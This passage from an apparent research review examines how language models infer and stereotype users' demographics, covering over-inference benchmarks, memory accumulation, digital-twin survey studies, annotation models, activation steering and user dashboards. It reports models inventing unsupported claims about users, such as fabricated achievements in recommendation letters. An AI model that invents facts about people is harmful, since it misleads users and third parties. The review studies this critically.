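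About three quarters of the unsupported claims were fabrications rather than stereotypes. Many would suit almost anyone, such as warm lighting and a few plants in the apartment. These details look like guesses based on the average person, although the study didn't test whether different users got the same ones. A tool that only searches for demographic stereotypes would miss most of the unsupported claims.

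Some tasks practically require invention. When a user asked what the model thought their home looked like, 58 percent of the claims were over-inference, compared with 27 percent for the birthday gift. Recommendation letters contained few stereotypes but many invented achievements, because such letters need achievements and the three facts included none. The judge counted these claims as unsupported even when the request called for them. An invented achievement in a letter to an employer could do a lot of harm, unlike an invented houseplant in a guess the user asked for. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer from the facts, the judge marked only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the inferences as incorrect.

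Models made unsupported claims least often about users who defy stereotypes, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and deadlifts 500 pounds. The over-inference rate was 37.0 percent for these counter-stereotypical users, 43.9 percent for neutral users and 44.8 percent for stereotypical ones. All 12 models had a lower rate for counter-stereotypical users than for stereotypical ones. Most of the gap came from stereotypes, which made up 7.6 percent of claims about counter-stereotypical users and 12.7 percent of claims about stereotypical ones. The most likely reason is that the three facts about each counter-stereotypical user already contradicted the stereotype. Unusual facts may also give a model more to write about, which would explain why fabrications were slightly rarer too.

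The lower rate doesn't mean that people who defy stereotypes get better service. Claims are categorized by whether the three facts support them, not by whether they are true. A guess that a software engineer lives in a modern apartment counts as a stereotype whether or not it is right, but it is more likely to be wrong about someone whose life doesn't fit the pattern. The rate was also lower only when such users mentioned something unusual. If the kindergarten teacher had mentioned only his job, there would have been no reason to expect fewer stereotyped guesses.

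### When guesses enter memory

An unsupported claim about a user may do little damage in one answer, but a system with memory can store and reuse it. Sun and colleagues tested this in a small pilot with two users and eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 averaged 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 by the eighth. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 15.5 to 104.5, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed at about 15. The five models whose memories grew fastest removed at most 5 percent of their entries per round. GPT-5.5 kept the entry "urban professional lifestyle" after a user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

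The pilot had only two users, too few for a general estimate. The instructions also barred the models from removing entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so the number of entries was almost certain to grow. The pilot counted inferred attributes without checking how many were reasonable. Its best evidence is that models given the same instructions differed, and that none withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it.

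Memories saved about real users look much better supported. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,050 such entries from ChatGPT. In 96 percent of cases, the user hadn't explicitly asked it to remember anything. Even so, a language model that compared the entries with the users' messages classified 77 percent as restating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14 percent as following logically from it, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. In one weakly supported entry, ChatGPT recorded that a user liked Nirvana after they asked for similar bands. Some of the apparently unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that the language model didn't have access to.

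These entries are short notes, whereas the MirageBench outputs were whole letters and profiles, so the two error rates aren't directly comparable. An assistant that stores only accurate facts could still embellish them when it writes. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, found that users can see only a fraction of the personal attributes that the assistants store.

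Storing a guess is especially harmful if the system later counts it as evidence. In the invented service, Denise's three ratings averaged 5.5 and the churchgoers' average was 4, which gave an estimate of 4.6. If the service also saves five guesses of 4, based only on her churchgoing, and later counts them as ratings, her real ratings make up 25 percent of the estimate instead of 43 percent, and the estimate falls to 4.4. The service also calculates $w$ as 0.67, as if it had eight real observations, so its confidence in the estimate rises even though it has learned nothing new about her.

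Sun and colleagues recommend labeling each stored entry as stated, inferred from particular evidence, or generated without evidence. A system could then exclude its own guesses from $n$. However, models may not label their own claims reliably. Qwen3-8B classified 13 percent of its claims as over-inference, while the judge classified 49 percent that way. Kimi K2.5 classified 58 percent of its claims as over-inference, while the judge classified 43 percent that way.

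## Does more information about a person replace the stereotype?

A system should have to guess less about Denise if it has a two-hour interview with her, or her answers to 500 questions, than if it has only three facts. Two large studies tested this by building digital twins, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, predictions based on the extra information were much more accurate than those based on demographics, but in the other, the extra information made almost no difference to accuracy.

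### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each participant spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life and views on society. They also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they answered the main questions again. In the November 2026 version, Claude Opus 5.5 read some of this material about a participant and answered further questions as that person. The researchers removed test questions that largely repeated something in the interview or another survey question.

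The main test used 150 General Social Survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The table shows how often the answers exactly matched the participant's.

| Source of the answers | Match (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3 |
| Model with a paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7 |
| Model with demographics | 60.4 |
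| Model with survey answers | 69.3 |
| Model with the interview | 69.4 |
| Model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5 |

Given only demographics, the model predicted people's answers barely better than a rule that gives everyone the most common answer. People repeated their own answers only 79.5 percent of the time, so that is a more realistic target than 100 percent. The model closed 5 percent of the gap between the rule's accuracy and that target when it had only demographics, and 67 percent when it had the interview and surveys together.

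Randomly deleting 80 percent of each two-hour interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so much of the benefit didn't require the full interview. The full interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten test questions and gave the model some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work.

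Park and colleagues also measured eight ways in which simulated populations differ from real ones.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and surveys | Real people | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57 |
| Distance from the real distribution (answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49 |
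| Correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60 |
| Share of variation along one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64 |
| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46 |
| Excess self-interest in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4 |

Richer information closed a median of 53.5 percent of the gap. The row on ideology is the closest to a stereotype in the everyday sense. A model given only Denise's demographics is likely to give her Republican views on nearly everything, while real people's attitudes follow their ideology much more loosely. Richer information reduced this distortion but didn't remove it. The improvement also depends on the model, since the older GPT-4o lost little spread even with demographics alone.

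The economic games were an exception. Participants decided how much money to share, whether to trust a stranger and whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and surveys, compared with 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants' own choices were consistent enough to predict, with a correlation of 0.90 over two weeks. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money is at stake.

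### Did every group benefit?

Park and colleagues also compared accuracy on the General Social Survey between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups. The gap by political ideology shrank from 7.9 percentage points when the model was given demographics to 5.2 when it was given the interview and surveys. The gap by education fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points, and the gap by income from 3.7 to 2.6. People of different ideologies also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers, so the remaining ideology gap may have little to do with the model.

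Other gaps didn't shrink. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. The racial gap was 1.8 points wider with interviews without surveys than with demographics. Gender made almost no difference, with a gap of at most 0.8 points in any version.

### Twins built from 500 answers

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the more pessimistic result. Its participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. Then 1,784 of them took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions in the role of each participant.

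The researchers measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was off by one sixth of the scale and scored 0.833. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins who did too.

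| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (GPT-4.1) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between the last two rows was not statistically significant. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve the best results. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious habits.

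Companies already sell simulations of this kind. Peng and colleagues mention Simile, a startup based on the interview research, which had raised $100 million.

### How correlation can rise without accuracy

Peng and colleagues illustrate the odd pattern in their table with two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only demographics might answer 3 for both. With full information, it might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still off by one point, but the answers now show which person feels less in control.

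A formula shows how the pieces fit together. For a single question, let $b$ be the error in the twins' average answer, measured in standard deviations of people's answers. Let $s$ be the spread of the twins' answers relative to people's, and $r$ the correlation. The average squared error, relative to the variance of people's answers, is

$$b^2 + 1 + s^2 - 2rs.$$

Rough values for the twins are $b=0.35$, $s=0.63$ and $r=0.20$, which give an error of 1.27. Raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, with $b$ and $s$ unchanged, reduces the error by only about 5 percent. The study measured absolute error, but the same logic applies. Predicting the real average answer for everyone gives an error of exactly 1, so the twins are less accurate than a prediction that ignores who the person is.

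In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalyzed the data from Peng and colleagues and three other datasets. In all four, predicting the other participants' average answer was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Once they removed the average answer to each question, the model explained little of the variation between people: 0.10 percent when given no information about them, 2.19 percent when given demographics and 4.44 percent when given the full record.

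The formula also shows that the right amount of variety depends on the purpose. For a given correlation, the error is lowest when $s=r$, so twins with a correlation of 0.20 should vary only a fifth as much as people do if the aim is to predict individuals. The same twins would be far too uniform for a pollster, who needs answers that vary as much as real ones.

Fine-tuning showed this conflict, because it made the simulated group look more realistic but its members less like the people they were supposed to represent. Peng and colleagues had also tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. According to Ahn and colleagues, the typical spread of its answers rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But it captured less of the stable differences between individuals on particular questions, which fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percent of the variation.

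### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the metrics. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study calculated correlations across the questions answered by one person, and these can be high just because nearly everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others. This probably explains why, with demographics alone, the study's simulations had a correlation of 0.73 with participants' personality traits, even though their average error was the same as if they had predicted the average for everyone. With the interview and surveys, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell by more than a quarter. The drop in error is better evidence that the model had learned about individuals.

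The metrics can't explain everything, though, because Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, calculated correlations in the same way as Peng and colleagues and got much higher ones. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, to build twins of 500 people. In one of the best configurations, Qwen3-30B had a correlation of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.717 when given 38 demographic facts about each person. Adding the person's answers to 728 other questions raised these to 0.59 and 0.767. The improvement was largest on questions where a model without any information about the person did badly.

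More capable models don't seem to be the main explanation either. Qwen3-30B is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. In the interview study, an open model with 27 billion parameters reached 69.0 percent without fine-tuning, not far below Claude Opus 5.5 at 72.8 percent. In the 19 studies, the twins still did poorly with newer models.

The most likely explanation is how closely the information was related to the test questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann randomly split one pool of survey questions into information for the model and questions for the test. For a test question about someone's job or home, the model would therefore usually have read that person's answers to closely related questions. Park and colleagues removed the closest overlaps, but they still used attitudes and life stories to predict other attitudes and facts about people's lives. Peng and colleagues used measures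 such as personality tests and puzzles to predict reactions to unfamiliar situations.

Ahn and colleagues found the same contrast within one dataset. On ten questions about people's support for policies, the model captured question-specific differences between individuals that made up 13.4 percent of the variation, compared with 0.4 percent on 29 other questions. People's views were about equally stable in both sets, so random answering doesn't explain the low figure.

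GPT-4.1 also used its information poorly. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.0 percent of the variation between people in the 19 studies, about twice as much as GPT-4.1 did. The regression was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. Even with that advantage, it left 91 percent unexplained, which suggests that a better model wouldn't have predicted people's answers well from those records either.

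*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used Dutch people's answers to one-off surveys before 2023 to predict their answers to a different set of regular surveys in 2023. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 first received 34 background facts about each person. Adding a summary of the person's earlier answers, along with the most relevant ones, raised exact matches by only 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4 went from 50.7 to 53.1 percent. The extra information did more to make the overall distribution of answers realistic.

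The explanation fits all of the results, including the failure in the economic games. One remark about fainting at the sight of blood is probably more useful for predicting whether Denise would enjoy nursing than 279 answers on personality tests. But these studies differ in many ways, so comparing them is only suggestive. A cleaner experiment would give the same twins two records of equal length, one related to the test questions and one unrelated.

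### Profiles, conversations and the group centroid

The form in which a model receives information about a person may also matter. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment by Stereotyping* that a demographic profile makes a model fall back on a stereotype, while a conversation preserves more of the person's individuality.

They took 1,000 people from the World Values Survey and asked seven models to answer 55 of its questions for each of them. In one condition, the model saw a profile listing the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In another, it saw a conversation of up to five turns in which the user asked for career or investment advice. For each user $u$, the researchers compared the model's answers $m_u$ and the user's own answers $h_u$ with the centroid $c_g$ of the user's demographic group. The homogenization rate is the share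 of users for whom

$$\lVert m_u-c_g\rVert < \lVert h_u-c_g\rVert,$$

so that the model's answers are closer to the centroid than the user's own. Averaged over the seven models, the rate was 66.2 percent with profiles and 43.8 percent with conversations. The human baseline is about 50 percent, which is the result of comparing each person with a randomly chosen member of the same group.

A lower homogenization rate doesn't show that a model knows the user better. Suppose Denise would answer 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and her group's average is 5. A model with a little evidence about her might guess 6. That is a good guess, but it counts as homogenization because it is closer to the group's average than her answer is. A guess of 1 is off by 7, but it would count as individual because it is farther from the average than her answer is.

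This is the shrinkage described in the previous section. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) restates the underlying result that predicting the average minimizes expected squared error. Here, that is the average answer of everyone who shares the features available to the model. Unless those features fully determine the answer, such predictions vary less than people's actual answers.

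The next table shows this calculation for an idealized case with 55 unrelated questions. The model's information explains 30 percent of the variation within the group, and the errors are relative to that variation.

| Answers given for each user | Average squared error | Homogenization rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own answers | 0 | 0% |
| The best prediction from the model's information | 0.7 | Over 99% |
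| The group's average | 1.0 | 100% |
| Those of a random group member | 2.0 | 50% |

By this metric, a stranger's answers look far more individual than the best available prediction, even though their error is almost three times as large.

### Signs that the difference is noise

With profiles, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest homogenization rate, at 28 percent, but its answers also matched users' own answers least well. Zhong and colleagues describe its behavior as consistent with random noise. In one example, a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia had asked it for career advice in one conversation and investment advice in another. After each conversation, it chose the option that meant "a great deal" of confidence in elections, but in one explanation it wrote that he had a great deal of confidence and in the other that he had none at all.

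The conversations also contained no real evidence about the users' values, because GPT-5 had written the users' side from the same demographic profiles. It therefore invented any opinion or concern beyond the profile, and a model that relied on these inventions would move away from the group's centroid without getting closer to the user.

For five of the seven models, answers matched users less well after either kind of conversation than with a profile, as measured by the correlation across each user's 55 answers. Six of the seven also gave less varied answers within each group. Answers can be both more uniform and farther from the centroid if a model shifts everyone in the same wrong direction.

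For the same users, GPT-5.1's rate was 20.7 percent after conversations about careers and 44.1 percent after conversations about investments. The topic probably wouldn't matter this much if the rate measured how well the model preserved users' individuality.

In a small experiment, Zhong and colleagues added statements based on users' real survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family, to the profiles given to GPT-5.1. Surprisingly, the homogenization rate rose from 81.4 to 93.3 percent. They suggest that the statements acted as demographic fingerprints. But better information could also have raised the rate by making the predictions more accurate, and they don't report accuracy for this condition.

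When the comparison was repeated with 80 real conversations from PRISM, three of four models gave answers farther from the group centroids after a conversation than when given a profile. The effect is therefore not an artifact of GPT-5's invented users, but the test still measures only distance from the centroid.

The study also measured how accurately models reproduce the differences between groups, and the results support part of their argument. With profiles, four of the models made the groups' typical answers 40 to 77 percent farther apart than they really are. With conversations, only two models exaggerated the differences, and by less. Profiles therefore seem to make some models exaggerate group differences, but the format may not be the whole cause, because only the conversation prompt told the model to adopt the user's perspective.

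### Better tests of individuality

Peng and colleagues used a test with a similar weakness. Their twins' answers were closer to those of demographics-only personas than to those of the actual people (an average distance of 0.132 against 0.252), which they interpret as stereotyping. Let $V_D$ be the share of variation between people that demographics can explain, and $V_I$ the share that all of the information can explain. If a model makes the best possible use of both, the squared distance between its two predictions averages $V_I-V_D$, and the squared distance from the person averages $1-V_I$. Its answers will look stereotyped whenever

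$$V_I < \frac{1+V_D}{2}.$$

If demographics explain 5 percent of the variation, even a perfect model would fail this test until the information it had explained 52.5 percent. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence of stereotyping.

Park and colleagues compared how often twins' answers exactly matched the person's answers with how often they matched a demographic prediction. Twins built from paragraphs that participants wrote about themselves matched the demographic prediction more often, by 15.6 percentage points. Twins built from interviews and surveys matched the person more often, by 3.6 points. On those questions at least, the extra information outweighed the demographic prediction.

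Ahn and colleagues ran a more direct test by reassigning each participant's predictions in the 19 studies to someone else in the same study. The share of variation the model explained dropped from 4.44 percent to at most 0.036 percent, so the twins contained some information about the people they represented. That information could still be demographic. Swapping predictions only between people with the same demographics would show how much of it was individual. If the twin of another Black Republican churchgoer of Denise's age predicted her answers just as well as her own twin did, her record would have added nothing beyond her demographics.

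### Learning from a person's past judgments

Research on annotation has compared individual histories with demographics more directly, because the same people judge many texts.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski and colleagues trained a model on toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, who each rated about 22 comments on average. The model had a separate output layer for each person. The researchers then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. This produced no significant improvement, and assigning people to the groups at random worked about as well. Information about one of a person's groups therefore added nothing measurable once the model had been trained on examples of that person's own judgments.

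That experiment used only one attribute at a time. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined age, gender, race and education in *Beyond Demographics*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They gave some versions of the model each person's demographics, and others an arbitrary ID number that let the model link all of that person's ratings.

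Demographics somewhat improved predictions for annotators who appeared in the training data. An annotator's identification number improved predictions much more, and adding demographics to the number didn't help. Demographics were almost useless for predicting annotators who were not in the training data.

If the model had learned how older women judge politeness, for example, that knowledge should have carried over to older women outside the training data, but it didn't. To find out why, the researchers compared annotators with unique and common profiles. Demographics helped most when nobody else in the test data had the same combination of attributes, and they brought no consistent gain for people with common profiles. A unique combination identifies one person. The model had seemed to learn about groups, but it had mostly learned to recognize individuals by their demographics.

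*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) appears to contradict this. It used richer combinations of attributes, adding politics, sexuality and, depending on the dataset, income, religion or parenthood. Its best model reached an $F_1$ score of 0.725 for judgments of hate speech, compared with 0.608 for a model with a separate output for each annotator. For toxic comments, the scores were 0.645 and 0.543. Zhang and Çöltekin argue that the separate outputs fail because each annotator provides too few examples, often about twenty, and that this also explains the null result from 2023.

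The paper's criticism of the older method is fair, but its own training and test data were separated by text, not by person. In the hate speech data, at most one of the 2,263 test annotators was missing from the training set. In the toxicity data, about two thirds of the test annotators also appeared in training. With eight or so attributes per person, many combinations must be rare or unique, so the model could again have used them to recognize individuals.

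The benefit of adding demographic information also depended on the program that converted the texts into numbers. With the program Zhang and Çöltekin chose for their main results, a model given only the text of possible hate speech scored 0.415. With another program, RoBERTa, the text-only model scored 0.702 and the best demographic model scored 0.710. The advantage on toxic comments was somewhat larger, at 0.645 against 0.613.

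The P-GenRM experiments on users' preferences were consistent with *Beyond Demographics*, since past choices helped an unmodified model more than demographic details did. Demographics may still matter in some cases. The raters in *Beyond Demographics* were all American, and most of the texts weren't about the raters' own groups. Knowing that someone is gay might help more in predicting how they judge a homophobic comment than how they judge the politeness of an email. To show that a model has learned how gay people in general judge such comments, researchers would have to test it on gay annotators whose judgments it has never seen.

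## When should an assistant use group membership, and who should decide?

An assistant with enough evidence about Denise would rarely need to know which groups she belongs to. Assistants usually have much less evidence, so someone has to decide how they may use group information until they have more. Three policies have serious arguments behind them.

Under a strict rule, the assistant ignores group membership unless the task requires it. This protects people like Denise, who are unusual for their groups and bear most of the errors when a model relies on group averages. The rule may also reduce accuracy very little, since demographics did not measurably improve predictions in the annotation studies once a model had a person's own past judgments. Auditors can check compliance by changing the user's race and seeing whether the answer changes. A company also can't sell Denise's religion to an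 advertiser if its system never infers it.

Under an invitation rule, the assistant uses group membership when the user offers it for that purpose. A student who says she is Black and asks which historically Black colleges have good nursing programs has told the assistant her race and why it matters. Another Black student may not want race to affect her list of colleges, and only she can say so. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues similarly argue that users should know when a model infers their identity and control whether, when and how it affects the answers.

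Under an inference rule, the assistant also acts on its own guesses when they improve the service. The main argument for this rule is that ignoring group membership isn't neutral. If the default recommendations suit White users best, an assistant that ignores race will keep serving them best. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) had five models recommend movies after conversations containing cues such as cultural references, foods and hobbies. Cues typical of Black users changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues typical of White users changed them in none. The default recommendations may already have been the ones for White users, which would support the argument, but the White cues could also just have been weak.

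Even inaccurate guesses can be better than a bad default. In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, assuming every user was a man would have been wrong for all 360 women. Using the model's guesses, and assuming "man" when it had none, would have been wrong for about 180 women and 56 men. Compared with the default, about half the women would be better off and the rest no worse off, but the 56 men would be worse off.

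### A medical, a cultural and a salary question

Suppose a woman who hasn't mentioned her sex reports nausea and extreme tiredness, which Weeber and colleagues mention as possible signs of a heart attack, and asks whether to see a doctor. The invitation rule fails her because she may not know that her sex is relevant. The strict rule lets the assistant consider her sex, since the question requires it, but the assistant doesn't know what it is. Under the inference rule, the assistant would guess, and might well be wrong.

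The assistant can also ask. Let $p$ be the probability that its guess is right, $L$ the harm from acting on a wrong guess, and $c$ the cost of bothering the user with a question. Asking is better than guessing when

$$(1-p)L > c.$$

If a mistake is 10,000 times as bad as an extra question, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.99 percent sure. If a mistake is only as bad as the question, as it might be for the color of a football, guessing is always at least as good as asking. For the possible heart attack, the assistant could also warn everyone about the symptoms without asking or guessing anyone's sex.

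The cultural question is harder. A student who asks for historically Black colleges gets the same list under all three rules. But if she asks only for five good nursing programs, under the invitation rule she may never hear about a historically Black college that would have suited her. The inference rule might help her if her messages suggest that she is Black, but it might also give worse lists to Black students who want something else, and none of them would know why they got their lists. It would be better to widen the list for everyone or ask what kind of campus the student wants, since both reduce the bias in the default without guessing anyone's race.

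For salaries, the strict rule gives the right answer, because the user's race has no bearing on what the job is worth. Even if race helps predict her offer because some employers offer Black women less, an assistant that lowered its recommendation for this reason would pass the discrimination on to her. Race becomes relevant if she asks whether she is underpaid because of it, but then she has raised the subject herself.

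The invitation rule therefore seems the best starting point, provided that the assistant asks about group membership when it matters and the user may not realize that it does. The assistant would then infer membership only in cases like the football example, where a mistake does little harm and the user can see and correct it.

### When a voice reveals age and gender

A speaker's voice may reveal their age even if they never mention it. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, tested whether models that take spoken input use such cues only when they should. They count demographic personalization as desirable only when the user explicitly requests it, which is a strict version of the invitation rule.

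In one part of the benchmark, the models chose between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations of what a speaker had said, without being asked to consider the speaker. In another, the instructions asked for an answer that fit the speaker's voice. For gender, the models chose between products that differed only in a label, such as a men's or a women's razor, or between health answers that depended on sex.

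The eight models were bad at personalizing on request. When asked to classify voices, they identified gender correctly for 95 percent of female speakers and 83 percent of male speakers on average. Yet they chose the right health answer for only 32 percent of the men, where random choice would give 50 percent. They chose the right answer for 83 percent of the women, but they also chose the women's answer 78 percent of the time when they had only a transcript with no information about gender. Most of their apparent success with women therefore came from a general preference for the women's answer.

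The results were no better for age, where the models had to answer in a style suited to either a child or an adult. Hearing the question instead of reading a transcript raised their accuracy by 61 points for children and lowered it by 47 points for adults, so speech pushed the answers toward the child's style regardless of the speaker's age.

Writing the speaker's gender into the prompt made gender personalization nearly perfect. But in the stereotype test, where the models had no reason to use demographic labels, adding them increased stereotypical choices by an average of 20 percentage points for elderly speakers and 5 points for women. The model Qwen3-Omni recognized 88 percent of elderly voices and made stereotypical choices about those speakers 53 percent of the time, close to an even split. That rate rose to 85 percent when the prompt included the speaker's age.

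This is a problem for the invitation rule. A user who mentions her age to get advice about pensions hasn't invited the assistant to use her age when she asks about laptops, but a model may use it for both. An assistant that follows the rule has to keep track of why the user mentioned something as well as what she said. The study used synthetic voices, two genders and mostly multiple-choice questions, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary spoken conversations.

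### Steering the model's estimate

In the topic study, instructions to ignore user characteristics had little effect on salary and benefits advice. Developers with access to a model's activations can instead change the activations directly.

Neplenbroek and colleagues did this with their linear probes. Using a probe's weights $w_g$ for group $g$, they changed the activations $h$ at some of the model's layers to

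$$h' = h + N w_g,$$

where $N$ sets the strength. They first tested this on the conversations in which users' interests clashed with their stated identity. When they steered toward the stated identity, its label had the lowest surprisal in more than 77 percent of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. The models also mentioned the stated group more often in their answers. Raising $N$ put more and more of the user's identity into the answers, until they consisted of nothing but the name of the group.

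These results show that steering can correct a model's estimate of who the user is, but they don't show that it improves advice. A woman who has been asking about car repair may not want the assistant to bring up her gender more often.

For users who hadn't stated an identity, the researchers steered the models toward the probe's "no information" class. This made the stereotyped group's label less likely for some attributes, but the models generally mentioned that group more often when answering indirect questions.

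Part of the explanation may be that this kind of steering adds something to the activations without removing the cue. If $w_0$ is the "no information" direction, steering changes the difference between the probe's scores for "Asian" and "White" by

$$N\,w_0\cdot(w_{\text{Asian}}-w_{\text{White}}).$$

If $w_0$ is equally unlike both groups, this is zero, so a model that leaned toward "Asian" because the user mentioned miso soup would still lean that way. This would explain why steering might fail, but not why it increased the mentions.

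### Removing the effect of a cue

Yan and colleagues tried to remove the cue's effect instead. They had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations on the same topics, with demographic cues in only one of each pair. They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to find the layers that carried the cue's effect. At those layers, the size of the difference between the paired conversations often predicted how much the movie recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87.

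They averaged these differences to get a direction $v$ of length 1 for race, gender or age, then changed the activations in three of the models to

$$h' = h-\alpha(v\cdot h)v.$$

When $\alpha=1$, this deletes the part of the activations that points along $v$. The largest value tested was 5, which leaves −4 times the original amount, so the method reverses and quadruples the signal rather than removing it.

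In Qwen3-8B, using the race direction at this strength reduced the share of movies associated with the user's race by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the other cues in the conversation. The larger figure is about two fewer such movies in every three lists of five. Changing a random direction had almost no effect, so the reduction wasn't just due to disturbing the model.

Yan and colleagues also report that the method moved Qwen3-8B's recommendations 2.5 to 9.2 times as far as an instruction to ignore demographics did. But they measured how far the plots of the recommended movies moved from those in a reference list, so irrelevant recommendations could also score well. Counts of movies associated with a group are better evidence, and they show a less impressive effect. The researchers tried to remove one of two cues in 18 combinations of model and identity. Movies associated with the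 targeted identity became significantly less common in seven of them, even though the researchers reported whichever strength worked best in each case.

The intervention sometimes also affected the other identity. In Qwen3-8B, using the race direction in conversations with race and age cues reduced race-associated movies by 13 percentage points and age-associated ones by 10. But in one Mistral-7B experiment, using the gender direction reduced gender-associated movies by 17 points and left race-associated ones almost unchanged. The intervention had little effect on scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, which changed by at most 0.6 points at $\alpha=1$ and fell by at most 2.8 points at $\alpha=5$.

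A more serious side effect is the loss of useful adaptation. Yan and colleagues note that removing the age direction could stop a model from recommending suitable movies to a child. The experiment also can't separate a user's identity from what she talks about. Someone who has just mentioned her family's Kwanzaa celebration may well want a movie about Black families, whatever her race. Yan and colleagues present the method as a way to study causes, not as a finished fairness tool, which seems right.

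### Letting users see and change the estimate

Steering leaves the decision to developers, but users get some say in it with TalkTuner, a dashboard that Yida Chen and colleagues built for an open model in 2024. The dashboard sits next to the chat and shows the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can change an estimate and see how the answers change. Neplenbroek and colleagues later adapted TalkTuner's method for their steering experiments.

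The Berkman Klein Center's *Black Box* (2025) describes a later version of the dashboard, which also includes racial background. Its sliders move as the conversation develops. A greeting like "Hi, how are you?" might move the age estimate from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might move it to older adult.

In the user study, people chatted with the system and said they appreciated seeing its internal state. The dashboard helped them expose biased behavior and made them feel more in control. But the sliders may not show what is shaping the answers, because they display a probe's output and probes can be wrong. One probe classified every user of Gemma as a child. TalkTuner's probes also learned from conversations that a language model had written to match particular kinds of user. According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, those conversations mostly conveyed the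 user's group through stereotypes. A slider may therefore show which stereotype Denise's messages resemble.

The ability to edit the estimate partly compensates for this. If Denise changes the gender slider and her career advice changes, she learns that the advice depends on gender, even if the original estimate was wrong. She couldn't find this out by asking the model, because its answer might be a false denial. If nothing changes, the advice may still depend on her topics or on an attribute that the dashboard doesn't cover. She can run this test only if the company that operates the model builds the dashboard.

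### Which inferences people accept

Users may not mind every inference. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that made inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. Each participant chose six inferences that stood out, and the tool added the ones it classified as most sensitive. The participants rated 215 inferences in total.

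They were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 on a five-point scale, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Their comfort depended on how surprising a conclusion was as well as on its content. Average comfort with intrusive conclusions was 1.7 when they were surprising and 3.2 when they were not.

Accuracy alone didn't make an inference acceptable. Participants judged 166 of the conclusions accurate, but thought 23 of those weren't useful for the system to know. They were uncomfortable with 15 of the accurate conclusions, such as one about legal records that touched on a participant's gender identity, and with 22 of the inaccurate ones. In one case, the tool took a detail from a job description the participant had pasted into the chat and treated it as a fact about the participant.

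Comfort also depended on who would use the conclusion.

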